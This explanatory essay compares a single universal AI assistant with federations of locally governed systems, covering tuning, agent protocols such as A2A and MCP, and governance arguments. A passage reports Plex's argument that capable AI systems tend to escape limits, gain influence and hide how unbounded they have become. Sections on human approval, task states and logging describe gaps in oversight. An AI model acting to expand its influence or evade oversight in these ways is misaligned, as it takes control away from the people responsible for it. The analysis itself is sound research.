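# One universal AI assistant or many locally governed systems: shared standards and their effects on safety

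## What does it mean for AI systems to be locally governed and interoperable?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Each of the best-known assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is run by a single company for all its users. A *universal assistant* is one AI system that serves everybody, under one provider and one set of rules. In a *federation*, many communities or organisations each govern their own system and connect it to the others under agreed *common rules*, the minimum requirements that every *member* must meet whatever its local rules. In an *open network*, AI systems can reach each other through public protocols, but their operators share no governing agreement.

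Local governance means that a community, such as a hospital, a company or a country, decides what its AI system may do and is responsible for the result. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* project describes AI "of, by, and for" communities and compares it to a local kami, a Shinto spirit that often belongs to a particular place.

### Models, weights and tuning

A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a *weight* sets the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples so that the model makes fewer errors. The result is a *base model*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,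 an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few hospitals or cities could spend that much. They can instead start from someone else's base model and train it further on a much smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Local tuning* is fine-tuning with a community's own data or rules. One inexpensive variant leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

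A community can also change a model's behaviour without any training. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software gives the model along with each user's request. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the weights as part of the model and the system prompt as an input that strongly influences the output. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes explicit norms, which a developer states in words or in documents that the system looks up, from implicit norms, which a developer instils by changing the weights.

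City staff can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in an afternoon, and anyone can read it afterwards. Tuning changes the model's weights, which nobody can read that way, but it can supply things that instructions convey badly, such as fluency in a language that hardly appears in the base model's training data.

An AI *system* combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or access to a database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example that GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A community can therefore govern a system without owning the model inside it.

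### Agents and protocols

An *agent* is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model produces a plan, the software carries out an action such as searching a file or sending a message, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop starts again. The software can also hold an action until a person approves it. When two agents exchange messages, one agent's actions come to depend on the other's, and the pair can behave in ways that can't be predicted from either agent's design.

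A *protocol* is a public specification of the messages that systems exchange, so that separately built systems can work together. An email from one company's server can reach another's because both follow the same published rules. Sharing a protocol also greatly reduces the work of connecting systems. If 200 organisations wanted their agents to exchange requests and each pair built its own connection, they would need 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 connections. With a shared protocol, each organisation builds one interface.

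An operator also needs to know who is responsible for an incoming request. A *credential* is data that others can check to see which organisation an agent belongs to or what it is allowed to do. *Revocation* means withdrawing a credential or permission so that other systems stop accepting it.

### Who sets the rules, and who holds the weights

One group can set an AI system's rules while another holds its weights, but discussions of "open" or "local" AI often conflate these two roles.

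One provider can set the rules for everyone, members can each set their own under an agreement, or the operators can have no rules in common. Reid and colleagues use the same division for systems of several agents.

A *hosted model* stays on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot undo the release. A host can also give every user a corrected version at once, whereas a developer who has released weights cannot make people replace their copies.

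Putting the two together gives six arrangements:

| Who sets the rules | The provider holds the weights | Each member or operator holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | Universal assistant | Copies under the provider's licence, which the provider cannot recall |
| Members, under an agreement | Federation on a hosted model: each community sets local rules within the host's limits | Federation on open weights: each member runs, and may tune, its own copy |
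| Nobody in common | Open network of agents on hosted models | Open network of agents on privately run copies |

A real federation could mix the two cells of the middle row, with some members renting a model and others running their own.

A community can have local rules for a model that someone else hosts, and something close to this already exists. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI still has final control. Localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and if national law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how it intends its models to behave, says that in its own consumer products, apart from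 compliance with local law, customisation may override only principles that rank as guidelines. The Estonian pilot is therefore a universal assistant with a local layer. It would become part of a federation if the schools wrote that layer themselves and agreed common rules with other members.

Local rules on a hosted model also last only as long as the host supports them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company is winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new tuning job. A community on this platform will still be able to write instructions and supply documents, but not tune the weights itself. Versions that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model underneath.

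Some services don't fit neatly into one column of the table. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, customers of Murati's company, Thinking Machines, use adapters to tune open-weight models on the company's computers. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes it as a bet that organisations want AI they can customise. A community can tune Inkling on the company's service, or download the full weights and tune it elsewhere, which would remain possible even if the service closed.

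Leibo and colleagues propose a division of responsibility for these arrangements. They picture a tree with a base model at the root, from which communities branch off their own versions, either directly or from a version someone else has adapted. The base model's provider would be responsible for the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and each community for what is appropriate in its own setting. They accept that the provider gives up some control, and that some communities will use their versions in ways the provider would never endorse. How much control it gives up depends on which column of the table describes the arrangement. A provider that hosts the model can keep enforcing its safeguards. Once the weights are public, people can train the safeguards away on their own machines, so the provider is mostly responsible for what it did before release.

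### An invented federation of 200 members

Imagine a federation of 200 members. A hospital co-operative runs an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records stay in the building. A city uses a hosted model and governs it with several pages of written instructions. A broadcaster in a minority language has tuned an open-weight model on its archive because general models handle the language poorly. The other 197 members, including schools, housing associations and firms, have a similar mix of arrangements. All the members have signed a common set of rules, and their agents exchange requests through the same protocols.

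The co-operative wants to send an elderly patient home. Its agent requests a wheelchair-accessible vehicle from the city's agent and sends instructions about the patient's medicines to the broadcaster's agent for translation into the family's language.

The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies up to mid-2026 and had not seen one deliberately connect agents across several of its own business functions through explicit protocols, let alone across 200 organisations.

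### Three kinds of interoperability

*Interoperability* is the ability of separately built and governed systems to find each other, exchange information and act on it correctly. Acting on it correctly is the hard part. A European Union text on EU Monitor warns against treating interoperability as purely technical, and the Friday afternoon request shows why.

Technical interoperability means that systems can exchange messages. The co-operative's agent has to find the city's agent, show its credential and send a request in a format that the city's software can process. A failure at any of these steps is usually easy to notice because an error comes back, and somebody then phones to resolve it.

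Interoperability of meaning is harder to check. Suppose the co-operative marks its request "urgent", which means within the hour in a hospital but before the end of the next working day in the city's transport department. The message arrives intact, the city's agent books a vehicle for Monday, and both systems record a success. The European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, a chapter of the European Interoperability Framework, gives a good short test for this layer: "what is sent is what is understood". The European Union wrote the framework for public administrations, not for AI. Agents that write to each other in ordinary language have the same problem, because ordinary words like "urgent" can mean different things in different organisations.

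Rules can also be interoperable, which here means that one body accepts another's tests. The co-operative may give medicine instructions only to translation systems that have passed a test for dosage errors. The broadcaster's agent has passed one designed by a university language department. If the co-operative doesn't accept that result, it has to run its own test while the patient waits. If each of the federation's 200 members tested every other member's agent, they would need 200 × 199 = 39,800 tests, and would have to repeat many of them after each update. If all members accepted one test per agent under the common rules, they would need only 200, but everyone would then depend on the quality of that one test.

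The European framework divides interoperability slightly differently, into technical, semantic, organisational and legal layers. The organisational layer covers how organisations align their working procedures. The legal layer, the closest to interoperability of rules, covers how organisations under different laws and policies can work together. Accepting somebody else's safety test goes further, because the organisation that accepts it takes on the risk that the test was poor. But the framework shares the aim of a federation, in that agreements should be detailed enough to deliver a joint service while leaving each organisation "the maximum feasible internal and national autonomy".

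### The same users with one assistant

Under the universal-assistant alternative, the same patients, residents, viewers and staff all use one system from one provider. The hospital's request for a vehicle no longer passes between separately governed agents. The provider can define "urgent" and test the translation of doses once for everybody. The 200 organisations control only the settings the provider offers them. If the assistant seems clumsy in the broadcaster's language, the broadcaster can only ask the provider to improve it.

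A fair comparison needs models of about equal ability on both sides, since otherwise a difference in safety might come only from the models. This is not quite possible when members run open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference with participants from 13 countries, estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability. Members that rent a hosted model do not have this lag.

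Four outcomes are worth comparing:

- *Oversight*: whether the people responsible can see what agents are doing, understand it and step in. In the Friday afternoon example, three organisations each hold part of the record.
- *Incident response*: how long it takes to notice a fault, stop the harm and repair every affected system. The provider of a universal assistant has one system to repair, while a fault in a base model that many members share may sit in a hundred separately run copies.
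- *Capability diffusion*: the spread of an AI ability from the few who first have it to many others. Diffusion brings translation to the patient's family, and it can also bring help with cyberattacks to people who could not have managed them alone.
- *Misuse*: deliberate harm by a user, an outsider or a member itself. What counts here is how hard it is to begin, and whether someone whom one system shuts out can carry on through another.

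## Why would anyone prefer many community systems to one universal assistant?

The case for many community systems is mostly about values and power. Its advocates include Taiwan's first digital minister and researchers at Google DeepMind. Because most of them still want some common rules, much of the dispute is about how much the communities must have in common.

### One set of values for everyone

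Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, makes the argument for many community systems in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). At present, a few companies choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what counts as aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that accords with human values and intentions. Tang sees no principled reason why such a small group could settle this for everyone, since societies with different histories rank values differently. A chart in the essay compares an earlier GPT model's answers to questions about values with those of people from different cultures. The more a culture differs from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resemble those of its people. The chart covers the model's default answers, so it doesn't show whether a few lines of instructions would close the gap.

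Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to scam advertisements, which in 2024 were using AI-generated likenesses of people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers to ask what the country should do. Then 447 people, representative of the population in age, education, region and occupation, deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament backed new laws unanimously within months, and Tang reports that the advertisements had disappeared by 2025. The episode is good evidence that ordinary citizens can agree on a rule quickly, but weaker evidence for community-run AI, because it led to national legislation and no community ended up governing its own model.

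Tang also wants assistants that communities tune to their own history, dialect and norms. Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, developed this idea into the Civic AI project. Its principles draw on Joan Tronto's ethics of care, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* lists all six: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The comparison with a kami falls under responsiveness and describes an AI system that serves one community and adjusts to its feedback. Tang calls such a system bounded. In the invented federation, the broadcaster's translation agent would get better at one language and would not seek new audiences. Tang and Green present their approach as a complement to existing methods of controlling AI, which they still consider indispensable for technical safeguards.

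A single provider could answer much of this by asking people what they want. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project by having a thousand demographically representative participants draft principles for a model's behaviour. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model trained on these principles was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on standard tests. But the provider still makes the final decision. OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec after surveying more than a thousand people worldwide, yet it rejected some proposals, including custom political content, as too risky. Laukkonen and colleagues would use citizens' assemblies to bring out the differences between groups, and would let a group that disagrees copy the rules, change them and leave.

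Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt a common assumption in thinking about alignment, that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. They drop the assumption, comparing it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which a geometer can keep or replace and still get a consistent geometry. Christians hold that each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it, yet they can live on the same street because courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise keep disagreements from turning violent. In their earlier theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues warned that aiming for alignment may mean one group imposing its values on others.

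Leibo and colleagues' most practical argument is that a universal assistant would be bland. A model that cannot tell which setting it is in has to behave acceptably in the strictest one, so a comedy writer gets jokes suited to a technical support desk. They expect this even if the single system is as capable as the specialised ones. A universal assistant could avoid the problem by learning more about each setting, and contextual information is the first of their own design principles. But much of that information is personal, and they recommend safeguards such as processing it on the user's own device, which is easier with local systems than with a central one.

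Giving up on convergence can be criticized as relativism. If people share no values, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could object when a town tunes its assistant to humiliate a minority. Leibo and colleagues answer that coexistence depends on procedures for handling conflict, and that societies can condemn extreme acts such as war crimes without proving that the rule against them is timeless. As in their earlier proposal, the base model's provider would also keep the fundamental safeguards. But someone has to choose those safeguards, and Leibo and colleagues warn that supposedly neutral minimum principles carry the assumptions of whoever writes them.

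Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a limit to shared standards by distinguishing safety, which means preventing harm, from positive alignment, which means helping people and communities flourish. They accept that safety can arguably be directed centrally to some extent. They argue that the pursuit of flourishing cannot be, because knowledge of what makes a life good is scattered among the people living it, and a central definition ends in paternalism or authoritarian rule. They contrast their approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values.

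A federation would then, roughly, put safety in the common rules and leave everything else to its members. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as safety. Their list of safety categories runs from help with biological weapons, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, to misinformation, bias and manipulation. Two communities that disagree about whether a religious teaching is misinformation will also disagree about whether it is a safety matter.

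### Many centres of partial authority

Both groups of researchers take their model of government from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She found communities that had managed such resources for centuries, along with many that failed, and worked out what the lasting ones had in common. Her findings contradicted the conventional view that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state controlled it or private owners took it over. The model they take from her, *polycentric governance*, has several overlapping centres of authority, each with power over only part of a matter.

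Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives the example of farmers in eastern Spain, where an association of irrigators on each canal allocates the water and monitors its own members. Disputes between communities go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries. The court sets the ground rules and leaves daily allocation to the associations. Elinor Ostrom called such layers "nested enterprises".

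In the invented federation, the hospital co-operative would decide what its agent may disclose about a patient. A medical licensing body would decide whether clinicians may rely on machine translation of doses, and the federation would decide how members can complain about each other.

Cosmos Institute admires Ostrom but sharply criticises most proposals for community-run AI. It argues that their advocates seldom explain which community should govern, or who draws its boundaries. They also seldom explain how to stop an organised minority from taking over, given that participatory design sessions usually attract activists, academics and professionals. Tang's practice of texting people at random partly addresses this problem, although recipients can ignore the messages.

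The analogy with water has another weakness. In the commons that lasted, the people who made the rules also bore the consequences, since irrigators who overdraw a canal run short of water themselves. But when a community loosens its AI system's safeguards, the harm may fall on outsiders its members never meet.

### Dependence on one provider

Even someone who expects all values to converge could object to a universal assistant, because whoever runs it has power over everyone who relies on it.

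The writer Ramez Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future with powerful AI. In the *singleton* future, there is one superintelligent system, and everyone's safety depends on its builders having been trustworthy, competent and first. In the *plural* future, almost everyone has access to capable models, and safety comes from people being able to use them to keep each other in check. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future but still prefers it. He argues that the burden of proof falls on those who want a singleton, because the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, whereas over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century.

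One reader replied that a great variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make the world safer. Naam had already given a partial answer in the essay, arguing that the printing press, the internet and nearly every other technology also did harm but improved life overall. Average benefits offer little comfort, though, if a single misuse could be catastrophic. A universal assistant is also less extreme than a singleton, because courts and governments can still constrain the company that runs it.

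In *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem*, Taylor, Kehler and colleagues (2025) make an economic argument against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. They argue that governments seeking AI for public benefit can either pay for expensive national infrastructure with no clear path to autonomy or fund scattered small applications, and that neither option does much to reduce those companies' power. They propose adding thousands or even millions of small local language models in which communities own a stake. Tang told the AI Now Institute that owning the machines would not be enough, because a country can have its own servers and still run a model whose values come from Silicon Valley or Beijing. Such a country has only spread out the terminals of a system that a central authority still controls.

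In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled on a dispute about this kind of dependence in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had refused to relax contract terms that barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department then excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on government technology purchases, and two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work as needed.

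The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for example to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile actors. An analysis by the industry association CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), reports that the majority disagreed and held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". The D.C. Circuit found that the restrictions Anthropic encodes into Claude gave "ample support" to the department's conclusion that keeping the model in its information systems posed a national-security risk. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage. She objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

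The dispute is not settled. In August a federal judge in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

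The judges were interpreting one statute, and they deferred to the department on national security. Still, if the US military could not be sure that a provider's model would do what it asked, a town council has much less leverage. However, a separate provider can also be a check on its customers as well as a power over them. The company could refuse the department over autonomous weapons and surveillance because it controlled the model. Had the department held the weights, it could have tried to train the restrictions away without asking anyone. A universal assistant makes this check fragile, because a government that wins one dispute with the provider could change the rules for every user.

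Federation may also leave much of the dependence in place. Cosmos Institute points out that a handful of laboratories control the most powerful models, whatever the communities using them decide, and that somebody has to pay for shared computers and enforce shared standards. Karl Marx made a similar charge against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, arguing that a change of owners does not decentralise production if the process itself needs a centre. Cosmos Institute proposes pressure from the buyers' side as a remedy. For example, a licensing body can refuse to certify clinics that use a tool its members judge unsafe, and an insurer can charge more to cover them. This works only while the clinics can switch to another system.

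### Trying things out in parallel

Late in her career, Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change. As Cosmos Institute recounts, she argued that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel without waiting for an enforceable global treaty, although the conventional view was that only such a treaty could work. They would learn more by trying different methods, and their own constituents could see whether they kept their promises.

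The same could happen with AI. Suppose 40 hospitals in the federation use AI to translate medicine instructions. Twenty have a pharmacist approve every dose, and twenty check one in ten. After six months they compare errors and delays, and some change their rule. Cosmos Institute adds that some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist until people use a system. Oncologists learn how to govern AI in cancer care by working with it, so a central regulator cannot collect that knowledge in advance. Tang told the AI Now Institute that central oversight of millions of agents would be a bottleneck, and wants co-operatives, advocacy groups and other bodies outside state and market to audit AI systems and test them with simulated attacks. Tang also expects central control to make the whole ecosystem more brittle, though this depends on how different the separate systems are.

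A universal provider could also run the hospital experiment, and would probably run it better. It could assign the two rules at random, count errors the same way everywhere and install the better rule overnight. Letting hospitals choose their own rule makes the comparison unreliable, because the most careful hospitals may be the ones that choose full checking. But the provider would test only the alternatives it had thought of, by its own measure of success, and it has little reason to find out whether a hospital would do better with a competitor's model. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has tried different institutions for alignment at scale, so the claim that many centres learn faster is still a prediction.

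### The case for one system

A single provider can pool spending on safety. Suppose each of the federation's 200 members can afford $50,000 a year. Together they could spend $10 million, enough for a serious team, but members who spend separately will mostly repeat each other's work. Pooled records also make rare faults easier to find. If a fault appears once in a million conversations and each member handles 10,000 a month, the federation will see it about twice a month, while a single member would wait more than eight years on average. Members can recover most of this advantage if they agree to share tests and incident reports. Cosmos Institute doubts that voluntary agreement is enough, because communities lack the money, technical capacity and legal authority.

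With one provider, an injured person also has only one party to hold responsible. If the elderly patient takes a wrong dose, the broadcaster can blame the base model, its developer can blame the broadcaster's tuning, and the hospital can blame both. Laukkonen and colleagues ask, but do not answer, to whom anyone is accountable when a system designed to support people's flourishing fails them. Defenders of polycentric governance argue that overlapping authorities help because a person who gets no hearing from one can appeal to another.

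Community systems may also fail people inside illiberal communities. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of nineteenth-century America, saw that a community can be decentralised and still unfree, because its members press each other to conform. A teenager in a strict religious town might ask the local assistant about leaving home, or a worker might ask the employer's assistant about unpaid overtime. A community system may give them the answer that the people in charge prefer, while a universal assistant can give them the same answer as everyone else.

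Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some traditions rank individual liberty below collective stability or institutional authority, but want the common framework to rest on values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. The option to copy the rules and leave helps a dissenting group but not a fifteen-year-old. A higher layer that can overrule a local one offers more protection. Leibo and colleagues mention the federal enforcement of desegregation after the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, when people who disliked the law had to obey it. A federation could similarly require every member to let its users reach an outside system. Uniform rules can also be illiberal, as China's requirement of socialist values shows.

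Plex, who has worked on AI safety for a decade, raised the broadest objection in a published conversation with Tang. Plex argued that a more capable agent can see further ahead and steer events towards outcomes it prefers, including ones that let it steer even better. In a mixed population, the most capable systems therefore gain ground. Looking after people takes resources, so systems that spend less on it gain on those that spend more. A simple requirement, such as making every system support 100,000 people, would not change this, because each system would use as few resources as the rule allowed. Unless the group as a whole has agreed to protect certain values and can punish defectors, systems that do not share those values gradually win out.

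Tang agreed with that much, but disagreed with Plex about bounded local systems, the kami. Plex thinks boundedness is unstable, because a capable system with some control over its own development tends to acquire more influence, and because unbounded systems make more money. Tang answered with the example of Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol committed countries to phase it out before the alternatives were viable at scale, and the deadline forced companies to develop them. Plex replied that Freon's replacements cost little, and that nobody has yet held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. Cheating would also be hard to catch, since hiding how unbounded a system has become is far easier than detecting it.

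Tang's other answer was subsidiarity: communities settle moral questions locally and pass unresolved conflicts up one level at a time, but never to the top. Plex found this "not implausible" but feared that every local step could look good while the whole system drifted towards something terrible. After the conversation, Plex still expected that a stable future with very capable AI would need a unified theory of alignment, but ranked Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches.

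Plex's argument concerns systems far more capable than a city's transport agent, and it rests on reasoning about incentives, not yet on any observed case. It also is not an argument for a universal assistant. Plex's example of success is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where many machine minds share a commitment to sentient life and would unite against any one of them that betrayed it. Plex calls this a kind of singleton because the values are unified, but it resembles a federation with enforced common rules more than one company's product. The objection applies most strongly to the open network, because its operators have not agreed to punish anyone.

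### Which claims evidence could settle

Several of these claims are predictions, and it is possible to say what would count against them.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| One assistant for every setting has to be bland | Given good information about each setting, it satisfies users as well as specialised systems built on the same base model |
| A universal assistant's values fit some cultures badly | The gap disappears when users add a short description of their community |
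| Many centres learn faster than one | Members keep their old rules after a neighbour's results reveal a better one |
| One provider gets more safety for the same money | Members who share tests and reports find as many faults per dollar |
| Careless systems displace careful ones | Members with strict safeguards keep their users and budgets beside lax competitors |

No experiment could show that a community is entitled to govern its own assistant. People can value self-government even where an expert provider would choose better, just as they defend elections without believing that voters are always right. Others will put the teenager's protection first, whoever runs the town. Naam's burden of proof also involves a value judgement about whether it would be worse to concentrate power needlessly or to spread a dangerous technology. Drawing the boundary between safety and flourishing takes both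 evidence and values, because researchers can count how often a system gives a certain kind of answer, but people have to decide whether that answer is a harm.

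## What do the shared protocols carry, and what do they leave out?

Members of a federation can check, warn or refuse one another based only on information that passes between their systems. Two recent protocols carry most of that information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases and calendars, and Agent2Agent (A2A), now at version 1.0, connects one agent to another. Both rely on older standards for identity and permission from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical specifications.

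In the Friday afternoon example, the hospital co-operative's agent has asked the city for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. Before sending a driver, the city's agent needs to know when the patient will be ready and whether the vehicle must carry oxygen. Its question to the hospital's agent goes through eight steps.

| Step | Standard that covers it | Who maintains the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hospital's agent | A2A, if the web domain is known; a general method is in preparation | Linux Foundation; IETF |
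| Reading its description | A2A agent card | Linux Foundation |
| Proving who is asking | Workload identity, OAuth | IETF |
| Delegating authority | OAuth | IETF |
| Opening and following the task | A2A | Linux Foundation |
| Using the hospital's tools | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
| Returning the result | A2A | Linux Foundation |
| Keeping a log | Only drafts so far | IETF |

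### Finding the agent and reading its card

An organisation that uses A2A publishes a short file, the *agent card*, at a fixed place on its website. The city's software already has the hospital's web domain from the original request, so it can fetch the card directly. If the request had specified only a hospital in the north of the city, the software would need a directory. A2A does not provide one, but anyone can build one.

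The IETF has begun to fill this gap. Its *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) charters a new working group to specify how software obtains the minimum public information about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it, its protocol and its services. In one intended setting, which is close to a federation, co-operating parties that already trust each other want to look up all of one organisation's agents. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, managing their identities and evaluating whether to trust them. During the July session that prepared the group, the security engineer Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that it would solve the really easy part and had no plan for anything difficult, according to the IETF's notes (2026). A narrow charter is more likely to produce a finished standard, but that standard will only help the city find the hospital's agent,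 not decide whether to rely on its answers.

The card lists the agent's name, the organisation behind it, its skills, its address and the proofs of identity it accepts. The hospital can sign the card cryptographically so that the city's software can detect any changes. The hospital fills in every field itself, so the signature shows who wrote the card but isn't evidence that the agent has the listed skills.

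### Proving who is asking, and on whose authority

The city's agent then has to prove its identity. Engineers call a running piece of software, such as this agent, a *workload*. The city's own computers issue each workload a short-lived credential that other organisations can verify, and the IETF's WIMSE group is standardising how this works across organisations. In August 2026 the group was adopting a draft on identity and authorisation for AI agents, as area director Charles Eckel noted in an IETF ballot comment (2026).

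A credential can identify a program or one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that discussions at the IETF's November 2026 meeting showed how loosely engineers had treated this distinction. Suppose the city runs 30 copies of its dispatch agent and an intruder takes over one. If all 30 present the same identity, the hospital can't block the compromised copy without also blocking the other 29.

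Once a system knows who is asking, it still has to control what they can access. The protocols do this with *OAuth*, the standard that people use to let one app read their calendar in another. OAuth replaces the password with a *token*, a small piece of data that gives its holder limited access for a limited time. When a discharge nurse approves the city's access, the hospital's server issues a token that lets the city's agent read one patient's pick-up details until six o'clock, without giving it a login to the patient records.

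The hospital's agent may pass part of the work to a second agent that handles ward schedules. An extension of OAuth called token exchange lets the hospital's agent swap the city's token for a new one that covers the narrower job and can identify both parties. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a July session in Vienna, record Justin Richer's observation that a hand-over often expands rights within a limited scope. For example, the scheduling agent is allowed to open the ward's diary, which the city's agent is not, but it doesn't need the patient's address. At the same session, Stephen Farrell objected that the authorisation information agents would have to pass around is very complicated, and that nobody had yet shown with a working prototype that software can handle it safely.

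### The message and the task

With the token in hand, the city's agent can send its question. Without the technical wrapping, the message looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "messageId": "city-0412",
  "contextId": "discharge-4471",
  "parts": [
    {"text": "When will the patient be ready, and must the vehicle carry oxygen?"},
    {"data": {"priority": "urgent", "replyBy": "15:30"}}
  ]
}
```

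A2A defines the outer fields. The message number lets the hospital's software recognise a duplicate, and the context number groups every message about this discharge. The parts hold the content, which can be ordinary language, structured data or a file. The city's programmers chose the words "priority", "urgent" and "replyBy". A2A transmits these words unchanged but doesn't define them, so the misunderstanding over "urgent" that sent a vehicle on Monday could happen even with a valid message.

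The hospital's agent can answer at once or open a *task*, a job with its own number and a state that the city's agent can look up. A new task starts as "submitted" and then becomes "working". If the hospital's agent needs to know whether the driver can help on a staircase, it changes the state to "input required", and the city's agent replies under the same task number. Another state indicates missing permission. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The states help with work that takes hours, because an agent that loses its connection can reconnect and check the task's state.

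The states don't show whether a person has looked at anything. The hospital may require a nurse to confirm the oxygen requirement, but the city's agent receives only the status "working" in the meantime. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion piece on which standards agents need, lists keeping humans in the loop among its open questions, along with whether standardising approvals would lead to prompt fatigue. A nurse who gets a confirmation request for every detail of 40 discharges a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

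### Tools, result and log

To answer, the hospital's agent consults the discharge schedule through MCP. An MCP server, a small program that gives access to the schedule, publishes a list of tools with a description of each and the inputs it expects. The agent's software picks a tool, sends the patient's case number, and gets back a time. The city's agent receives no record of this exchange, so it can't tell whether the time came from the schedule or the hospital's model made it up.

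People also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach other agents, by presenting an agent as an ordinary tool. MCP's *Agents Charter* acknowledges that this leaves delegation, capability discovery and multi-turn conversations to ad hoc conventions. The charter's working group is building on a feature called Tasks, for jobs that outlast a single call, and is studying which other gaps require a change to the protocol. Maxwell Gerber pointed out in Vienna that MCP was also about to drop its built-in sessions. Without them, each call has to carry whatever the server needs to process it. This makes large services easier to run, but software that links a tool call to a particular discharge must track the connection some other way.

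The hospital's agent reports back over A2A that the patient will be ready at 16:10 and that the vehicle must carry oxygen. This result is an *artifact*, the protocol's name for a task's output. The task's state changes to "completed", which means the hospital's agent regards the job as done.

Logging is the least standardised step. Each organisation keeps its own logs in its own format, and there is no agreed way to link them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Without linked logs, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

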